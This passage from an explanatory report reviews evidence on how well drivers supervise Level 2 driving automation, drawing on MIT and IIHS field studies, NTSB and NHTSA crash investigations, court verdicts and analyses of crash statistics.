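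Researchers have rarely recommended eliminating supervision. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the advice in influential studies of human supervision into six groups. Around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting the supervisor's understanding or making better use of the surroundings. Fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role. De Winter and other researchers at Delft proposed one way to avoid it, in which the person drives and the computer takes over only when a camera detects distraction. They didn't want the car to indicate whether this backup was active, since drivers who know they have a backup may rely on it.

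### How rare the failures were

The failures in these experiments were much more frequent than those of a good Level 2 system.

| Experiment | How often people had to respond |
|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 12 times in 20 minutes |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | 2 or 7 times in 10 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues | About once every 2 minutes |
| George and colleagues | About once every 2 minutes |
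| Victor and colleagues | Once or twice in 30 minutes |
| Nkusi and colleagues, faultless system | Once in about 2 hours, over five drives |

If a car's automation fails once every 5,000 miles, a driver averaging 60 mph would encounter a failure about every 83 hours on average. Fifty participants would have to drive more than 4,000 hours in total to produce fifty failures. No laboratory can easily run a study that long, so researchers stage a failure early and make it serious enough to matter.

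Staging can bias the miss rate in either direction. Complacency probably grows over months, which would make the miss rates in these short experiments too low. But experimenters choose events that leave only a few seconds to respond, whereas many failures on the road leave more time or cause no harm. The measured miss rates may therefore be too high for an average failure.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Two members of staff rode in the Volvo throughout, which should have encouraged drivers to pay attention. In Nkusi and colleagues' Munich study, drivers with the faultless system took longer glances away from the road as the sessions went by, but shorter ones on the last drive. The researchers suspect that some participants expected something to happen in their final session. Owners on an ordinary commute have no such hint, though they have a much stronger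 reason to avoid a crash than anyone in a simulator.

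## Studies of drivers using these systems on the road

Researchers can study owners on ordinary trips by putting cameras in their cars. These *naturalistic* studies have no staged failures, and drivers choose when to use the automation. The result most favourable to Level 2 comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT studied owners using Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers within a lane and keeps a gap to the car ahead. They identified 8,729 difficult moments and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one.

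### Taking over at difficult moments

The data came from 21 cars that covered 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them on Autopilot, according to excerpts from the paper in the forum thread *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*. Annotators reviewed 18,928 disengagements, when Autopilot switched off and the driver took over. They looked for "tricky situations", meaning challenging scenarios on the road, and several people judged each driver's response until they agreed on whether it was timely.

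Drivers usually acted before they had anything to respond to. In *MIT Study*, the Slashdot contributor Rei breaks down a slightly lower count of 8,682 situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and reacted promptly in 4.5%. The other 4.9% fell into neither group, and no response was late. In the discussion under Rei's summary, one of the study's drivers reports learning that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, which accounted for many of that driver's disengagements. On highways, the same driver watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

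A crest is a limitation in Koopman's sense, because a driver who knows about it can plan for it. The study is good evidence that owners learn such limits and act on them, but it provides less evidence about sudden errors that nobody could anticipate. Della Cava (2018) reported in *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* that the car itself initiated only 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements in an early stage of the project. Drivers chose the timing of nearly all the others.

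Fridman and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Owners explored the system and learned where it struggled, and it was imperfect enough to keep them alert. In daylight, they dealt with a tricky situation every 9.2 miles on average, or about every nine minutes at 60 mph. The researchers suggest that a successful system may be one that is far from perfect and makes its imperfections clear. This is close to Koopman's argument about stop signs, so a good result with early Autopilot doesn't contradict him. Sixteen of the 21 cars had Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware.

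The researchers also set limits on their conclusion:

- The dataset is too small to show whether Autopilot is safe.
- The results may not apply to other drivers or other versions of Autopilot.
- The sample leaves out challenging situations in which Autopilot stayed on.
- The findings depend on human judgement of the recordings.
- Monitoring systems that keep drivers attentive may still be very useful.

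The third limit matters most here because the sample excluded any event in which a driver failed to notice a problem and Autopilot stayed on. If the car drifted over a line and corrected itself just before the driver looked up from a phone, that would not count as a miss. The researchers therefore found zero late responses partly because of how they selected events.

Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, adds the objection that the drivers were volunteers, some of whom the team found through Tesla forums. He thinks enthusiasts or shareholders would be on their best behaviour in front of a camera, though he admits that his bad relations with Fridman affected his view. The driver on Slashdot remembered the cameras perhaps 1% of the time, which suggests that the effect of being on camera may fade but doesn't show whether the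 volunteers were typical drivers.

### Where drivers look and what they do with their hands

*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, by other MIT researchers (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), studied 16 Tesla owners on highways in free-flowing traffic. Drivers' behaviour changed as soon as they engaged Autopilot, not only after it had been on for a long time. Glances downwards and to the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%, although Autopilot required hands on the wheel.

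The change came too early to be a vigilance decrement, the decline in attention that develops during prolonged monitoring. Drivers seem instead to have chosen to use their spare attention for something else as soon as they handed over the steering. If so, a break every half-hour would do little to help.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, the group also modelled where drivers looked around the time they switched Autopilot off, using 290 such occasions in non-critical conditions. Off-road glances were longer on average with Autopilot on, according to a press account in the blog post *important issue with teslas autopilot* (2021). Drivers were more likely to check their mirrors and side windows when driving manually. The researchers suggest that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, and that the mistake is reinforced when the automation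 performs well.

These results and Fridman's come from overlapping teams at MIT. Bryan Reimer, who presented the early Autopilot findings in 2018, also co-wrote the glance studies. Both sets of findings can be true, since a driver may look down for longer on an empty stretch and still switch Autopilot off before every awkward exit. This works for hazards the driver can predict, but a long glance is dangerous when something unexpected happens during it.

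### How behaviour changes over four weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, worked with MIT to follow people from their first day with a Level 2 system. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes how ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control (Level 1) and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring (Level 2). At first the volunteers were about equally distracted in every mode. After a month of using Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

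With adaptive cruise control, these volunteers were about as distracted as in manual driving, or less so. SAE's scheme gives the driver the same duties at both levels, but the volunteers carried them out differently once the car took over the steering.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, extended the trial to 29 drivers. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. They analysed about 8,600 miles of driving on limited-access roads, such as motorways, and coded every second of video for tasks that occupy the eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, using the car's controls, eating and grooming. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on them.

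| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were at first less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but in the second fortnight they were more distracted when using it. Group A drivers went from having both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time to 6.2%. Group B drivers almost never let go of the wheel, but the share of their Pilot Assist time spent on tasks such as eating and grooming rose from about 1% to 24%.

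Group C drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Their software steered more continuously than Group A's, which fits the idea that drivers supervise better automation less. But in training, researchers had emphasised the limits of the systems to Groups A and B, and the benefits to Group C. Group C also drove far more and used the automation more, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed to the distraction.

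The last column of the table is a reason for caution, because Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, including roughly nine minutes of distraction. In the second fortnight, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in all such tasks combined was statistically significant only in Group B. Group C had much more data, but its clear difference was in the first fortnight. The effect is in the same direction in all three groups, but its size is very uncertain.

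Reagan and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from McDonnell and co-workers, who measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks of using a partially automated car. At first, the drivers' workload was similar with and without the automation, but after six weeks it was higher with the automation. If supervision is hard work, the higher workload could mean that these drivers were supervising properly.

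Distraction under automation does not necessarily make a drive more dangerous. Reagan and colleagues observe that, other things being equal, a person who eats a sandwich should be safer with lane centring than without. But safety also depends on how much more often people do so because the car is steering, and the researchers conclude that the net effect on safety is unclear. They published a later version of the work as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025).

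### Learning the timing of the reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to a driver monitoring system. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The car checked attention by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent message and a flashing blue light, then added tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

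The drivers received 3,858 reminders, and in 98% of cases they responded before the first tone. The table shows how the estimated rates changed.

| Reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at the silent first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Went further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it became annoying. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Over the month, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points in the seconds around a silent reminder. Drivers had begun to use the reminder as a timer, which fits Hollnagel and Dekker's concern about solutions that worsen a problem.

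Around silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over a shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but the share they spent looking at the car's screen fell by 8. Their total time looking at the road therefore probably changed very little.

The reminders themselves had faults. In 52% of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, but the sensor needed a slight turn and could not detect a light touch. In 3% of all cases, the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The message, meant to keep drivers watching the road, also briefly drew their eyes to the central screen, about once every three miles by the fourth week. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% just before a silent reminder to 56% during it, mostly because they were looking at the screen.

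Penalties seem to have worked better. Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times, but only once in the fourth week. Twelve of the lockouts involved the same person, so a sample average may hide the few people who supervise worst. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around reminders, and all their drivers were new to both the system and the car. The researchers don't know whether the drivers' behaviour had settled by the fourth week.

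### Hands-free and city-driving systems

Hands-free systems monitor drivers with cameras instead of steering-wheel checks. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer recorded 14 drivers at moments when the automation switched itself off. In their 2023 journal article on this work, Gershon and colleagues report that drivers then made shorter glances at the road and looked back and forth between the road and the instrument cluster. The researchers think drivers may have been checking what had happened or whether the system was still on. Drivers therefore had to work out the state of the car and the traffic at the same time. If the system had failed silently, they would have had no prompt to look.

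Tesla has by far the most data on city driving. Its *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, covers nearly 2 billion miles that customers drove with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2025. The monitoring system warned drivers in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, and prompted them to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive when the car starts a manoeuvre.

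The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. A warning shows only that the driver's behaviour crossed a threshold in Tesla's software. Mueller's drivers learned to stay just short of the unpleasant stages of a warning sequence, and drivers who do the same with a camera would appear attentive in these figures. The absence of a warning also does not establish that the driver would have stopped a bad lane change, since some of Victor's drivers were looking straight at the obstacle when they hit it. Even 2.5% amounts to almost 13 million lane changes.

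Tesla also reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with the system on than in manual driving with active safety features. But it acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, so they may use it on easier trips or when they are more alert. In a study in Europe, Tesla found that over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check before the car crossed the lane line. That study used engineering vehicles rather than customers' cars, and a glance at the screen counted as a check.

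### Why the studies can disagree

The studies measure different parts of supervision, and none of them measures all of it.

| Study | Drivers | Supervised driving | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | Owners of 21 Teslas | 112,427 miles | Timeliness of responses when Autopilot went off |
| Morando and colleagues | 16 Tesla owners | Highway trips in free-flowing traffic | Glances and hands |
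| Reagan and colleagues, 2024 | 29 people in borrowed Volvos | 31.5 hours, or about 2,000 miles | Distracting tasks and hands |
| Mueller and colleagues | 14 people in borrowed Teslas | 12,161 miles | Behaviour around reminders |
| Tesla | Customers | Nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 | Warnings before lane changes, among others |

Drivers in Fridman's study did well on a measure that credited them for choosing when to take over. Those in Reagan's and Mueller's studies did worse on measures that penalised them for looking away or letting go of the wheel, whether or not anything was happening on the road. Someone who mostly drives a familiar commute could score well on Fridman's measure and badly on Reagan's for the same trip.

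Drivers in the samples also differ in experience. The data from borrowed cars cover the first month, when people are still learning, while owners may have had their cars for years. Niedermeyer quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. If that is right, a four-week trial ends before the most dangerous period begins. The systems also changed. Owners of cars with early Autopilot had something to deal with every nine minutes, but drivers using later systems with the same Level 2 label may get much less practice.

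A diary can record what a driver expects the car to do, which cameras can't. Those expectations were decisive on the Volvo test track. Endsley kept a diary for six months while driving a Tesla Model S and published it in 2017. She reported confusion about which mode the car was in, unexpected interactions between modes, a susceptibility to distraction and more variable awareness of the situation. Her account is useful because she had these problems despite having studied situation awareness for decades. But it describes only one driver, who knew which problems to look for.

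### How many miles it would take

The failures at issue are so rare that most of these studies probably contained none that ended badly. If an event occurs on average once every *M* miles, the chance that a study of *N* miles contains none is *e*^(−*N*/*M*), so the study must cover about 3*M* miles to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A crash with Autopilot on is a rough substitute for a failure that the driver missed. It is imperfect, because another driver may have caused the crash and many missed failures do no harm. Tesla counted one crash per 2.87 million Autopilot miles in early 2019, according to The Drive's *Frequency of Tesla Autopilot Crashes Up, Human Error Down in Q1 2019*. At that rate:

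3 × 2.87 million = 8.6 million miles

The minimum of 8.6 million miles is about 77 times the Autopilot mileage in Fridman's study, which had only a 4% chance of including even one crash. Mueller's study had a 0.4% chance. A thousand owners who each drove 8,600 supervised miles in a year would probably have at least one crash between them, but researchers would need around 100 crashes, and 287 million miles, to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The required mileage rises as the systems improve. For late 2022, Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* gives one crash per 4.85 million miles, which raises the minimum to 14.5 million miles.

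The 8,729 tricky situations in Fridman's study occurred once every 9.2 miles, so they represent about 80,000 miles of daytime driving. By the same formula, zero late responses over that distance is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every 27,000 miles. At that upper limit, someone who drives 10,000 supervised miles a year would respond late about once every two years and eight months.

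Only manufacturers have fleets large enough to better estimate how often drivers miss a system's failures. Tesla's cars would have crashed hundreds of times over their 2025 mileage at either of the company's earlier Autopilot crash rates. But calculating that miss rate also requires a count of the failures that drivers caught, and a car's data log doesn't necessarily show why a driver took over. Someone would have to review the takeovers and judge what the car was about to do, as MIT's annotators did for fewer than 19,000 takeovers.

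## Crash investigations and crash statistics

Many crashes with a Level 2 system switched on happen because the car makes a mistake and the driver does not correct it in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, has examined several closely enough to establish what the car failed to handle, how long the driver had to react and what the driver did. NHTSA, which can order recalls, has reviewed nearly a thousand crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use.

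### Three Autopilot crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet away. At 74 mph, that gave the Tesla driver up to 10.4 seconds, but he did not brake or steer. The 10.4 seconds is an upper limit because a witness saw the Tesla come over a crest before the truck began to turn.

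Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, and no manufacturer that NHTSA contacted said its emergency braking was designed for it. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, where nothing should cross, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build such limits into their systems instead of leaving them to the driver.

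The Board also criticised how the car monitored its driver. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the steering-wheel sensor detected his hands for 25 seconds in total. The Board concluded that such a sensor is a poor measure of attention. It attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing him to disengage for so long.

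In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered Walter Huang's car out of its lane towards the barrier between the motorway and an exit, then accelerated. The car began to move left about seven seconds before impact, and Huang did nothing to stop it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that he had been playing a game on his phone. The steering error was a misbehaviour in Koopman's sense, but it developed slowly enough that a driver watching the road might well have corrected it.

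In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. As in the similar crash at Williston, the driver did not brake or steer, and he died. He had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier, which is too short a time for a vigilance decrement but fits the immediate change in behaviour that Morando and colleagues recorded. The road also had cross traffic, and the Board had wanted such systems not to operate on roads of that kind.

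### Two crashes with a camera watching the driver

The Board's latest investigation concerns BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Ford had already restricted hands-free driving to mapped motorways and used a camera to track the driver's gaze, both of which the Board had asked of other companies. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise still hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people.

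In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal standard. The road was lit and the sight line was 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB recovered a record of where he looked in the last five seconds:

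| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Ford's software rated him attentive throughout. It warned a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the count. The Board estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The monitoring system in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, which also added up short glances away from the road, would probably have warned him again.

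Another warning might not have been enough, though. The Ford had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The second warning left him time to stop, but within three seconds he was looking mostly at the screen again. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

He also could not have learned from the owner's manual how the car would behave. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The manual warned that the system was not for avoiding crashes but did not mention this limit. Even a driver who had read it carefully would therefore have lacked a fact needed to judge when to use the feature, and making that judgment is one of the Level 2 driver's duties.

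The Philadelphia crash happened a week later in a motorway work zone. The Ford's driver was driving at about 72 mph where the speed limit was 45, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre (the legal limit is 0.08). The camera recorded her as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash. A still image shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, and the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

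Prosecutors later charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation, so this crash is weaker evidence about supervision than the one in San Antonio. But it shows a weakness in the monitoring that a sober driver could exploit just as easily.

Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on, but it did not brake in either crash. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact. Bainbridge's argument that a fast-developing fault needs an automatic response therefore holds for Level 2 only if that response works at motorway speed and in the dark. The NTSB calculated that braking from 146 feet would have cut the impact speed from 74 mph to about 39 mph. It cites crash research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about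 76% for the higher speed and below 1% for the lower.

The Board published its conclusions in March 2026. It attributed both crashes to overreliance on automation and distraction, and in Philadelphia to alcohol as well. Its main recommendations were:

- NHTSA should require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2. The monitoring should add up short glances away and distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.
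- NHTSA should also require these cars to record what the automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 that cover maximum speeds and ways of keeping drivers engaged by design.
- Ford should improve its monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

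AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers.

After the Mountain View crash, the Board also asked SAE to work with NHTSA on performance standards for monitoring Level 2 drivers. NHTSA told NTSB investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, and the Board closed the request, recording SAE's handling of it as unacceptable, with no response received. This weakens Wendling's defence of J3016, which was that other SAE documents would fill in the detail.

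### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) describes the agency's first investigation of Autopilot, which followed the Williston crash. The agency closed the investigation after seven months without identifying a defect or any incident in which the system had not performed as designed. This reasoning resembles SAE's distinction between design limitations and system failures.

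A second investigation, prompted by Teslas hitting emergency vehicles at the roadside, reached a different conclusion. According to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*, NHTSA had found by June 2022 that drivers could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact.

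NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's final analysis of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully in use or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

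For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54%. Most of these drivers had more time than Victor and colleagues gave drivers on the Volvo test track. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. They crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for driver engagement, so a driver could pass the car's check without supervising the car.

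NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on the driver with few restrictions on where Autopilot could operate. Its closing summary describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and the agency concluded that this gap led to foreseeable misuse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car it had fitted with Autopilot after concluding that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

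NHTSA also found 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel a little. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer stayed in its lane. In 43 of the 55 crashes that investigators studied closely, the car crashed within five seconds. Endsley had noted similar confusion about which mode the car was in in her diary. A supervisor has to know what the system is doing as well as what is on the road, and Autopilot made that harder by switching off its steering when a driver tried to adjust it. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it.

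A driver can also believe that the automation is on when it is not. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he told reporters in August 2026 that he had wrongly assumed it was engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. His car veered into the oncoming lane, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. A count of crashes with Level 2 engaged would exclude this one, even though years of using the system probably contributed to it.

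According to the news site ArcaMax, NHTSA still had an open investigation into BlueCruise in spring 2026 and another into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, after several crashes, one of them fatal.

### Dividing the blame

Courts have had to decide how much responsibility the driver bears for a failure of supervision. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

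In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

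Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in July. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

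The Benavides verdict shows that a maker can share liability even when the driver plainly neglected the job SAE assigns them. Carscoops still told its readers in September 2026 that only the driver is liable in a Level 2 crash. A verdict does not, however, measure how well people supervise.

Chinese criminal courts have held drivers responsible. In December 2026, 经济日报 (Economic Daily) reported a Suzhou case in which a man whose tyre had burst walked about 50 metres behind his car to set out a warning triangle. A driver surnamed Liang, using a Level 2 navigation feature, hit and killed him. The court found that the system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles on the road, and gave Liang a suspended sentence of 11 months. In a second case, in Zhejiang, a driver was looking at his phone with cruise assistance on when his car, travelling at 106 km/h, hit a man who had just rescued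 someone from an overturned van. The driver was sentenced to a year and nine months.

The Suzhou court treated the system's inability to detect stationary obstacles as a reason the driver had to watch the road. In a civil claim such as Benavides, lawyers can use the same kind of limitation against the manufacturer. Both approaches can be right, because a driver can be negligent even when the car's design makes negligence likely.

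### Whether Level 2 lowers the crash rate

If drivers supervise well enough, cars with Level 2 should crash less than similar cars without it, or at least no more. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS tested this in 2024 with Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She compared cars with Level 2 to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. According to the NTSB, she did not find a lower crash rate with Level 2 after accounting for factors such as headlight quality. The IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no clear additional benefit in insurance claims. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, not a safety feature.

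These comparisons include every trip, so they capture any bad habits that carry over into manual driving. But they count cars fitted with Level 2 rather than miles driven with it on. Suppose that owners use the system for a quarter of their miles, mostly on motorways, and that those miles would normally produce a tenth of their crashes. Even if the system halved the crash rate on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%. Researchers would need about 6,000 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A modest harm would be equally hard to detect. The cars are also old, and their systems did much less than current ones.

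Tesla's figures look far more favourable. The company compared its early 2019 figure of one crash per 2.87 million Autopilot miles with one per 1.76 million miles in Teslas driven without Autopilot but with active safety features, and with a US average of one per 436,000 miles. The comparison with the US average makes Autopilot look more than six times as safe as ordinary driving.

Much of that advantage comes from counting different things. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. If 18% of the crashes in the US average did so, the comparable figure would be roughly

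436,000 / 0.18 = 2.4 million miles per crash

This would reduce Autopilot's advantage from more than sixfold to about 20%, before adjusting for Teslas being newer than the average car and people using Autopilot mainly on highways.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids the first problem but does not account for the difference in roads. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect, and that Teslas crash once per 3 million miles on motorways and once per 1.5 million elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, Teslas would crash once per 2.7 million miles with Autopilot and once per 1.8 million without. These inputs are invented, but they nearly reproduce the gap in Tesla's figures. Those figures are therefore compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm from Autopilot.

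Comparing carmakers is even harder. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. The NTSB attributes much of the difference to reporting, because Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators.

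The reports also don't include the number of miles driven with each system on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. In 2017, the Board asked NHTSA to require carmakers to supply that mileage. The Board closed the request in 2026, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable.

### Successful interventions and hindsight

Investigators hear about the failures that drivers missed but not about those they caught. NHTSA's data include 211 frontal crashes over more than five years. Drivers would have had that many crashes if they had met about 21,000 comparable hazards and caught 99% of them, or if they had met about 2.1 million and caught 99.99%. The crash files would look the same in both cases, although drivers in the second would be a hundred times less likely to miss a hazard.

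NHTSA started from crashes and found late responses in almost all of them. Fridman and colleagues found no late responses among Autopilot owners, but their sample had the opposite bias because it left out failures during which Autopilot stayed on. Because of these biases, neither sample can be used to estimate how often drivers miss a failure.

NHTSA also did not compare the crashes it reviewed with crashes in manual driving. Drivers who hit a stopped vehicle were often looking elsewhere, with or without automation, so the share who braked late would probably be high in any set of such crashes. The 82% figure is good evidence that these drivers were not supervising, but it does not show how many of them would have been paying attention without Autopilot.

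Hindsight also distorts the cases because an investigator knows which vehicle was stationary and measures how long it was in view, whereas a driver has to work out that it isn't moving. The NTSB acknowledges this difficulty in San Antonio, where traffic was light and nobody would have expected a stopped car. The main cue was probably how fast the Honda's image grew, which is *wv*/*d*² for a vehicle of width *w* at distance *d*, approached at speed *v*. People typically notice this growth at around 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide approached at 74.7 mph, that happens about 140 metres away, or 4.2 seconds before impact. A driver who then took 1.5 seconds to start braking hard would need about 130 metres to stop. The 12 seconds of clear view therefore overstate the time available, although the Honda's lights probably gave an earlier clue and a driver could also change lanes.

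People miss more hazards when they expect few of them. The Board cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and co-workers in which people watched very brief clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A Level 2 driver on an empty motorway at night has even less reason to expect a hazard.

The best way to guard against hindsight when judging these crashes is to look at what other drivers did at the same spot. In San Antonio, a woman driving without even cruise control reached the same Honda shortly before the Ford did, and changed lanes quickly but without jerking the wheel. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

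## Surveys of drivers and proposed replacements for the levels

Surveys are a poor way to measure supervision because drivers often misjudge their own attention. The Ford driver in San Antonio, for example, said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Surveys are more useful for finding out what people think a system can do and what it requires of them.

### What owners say

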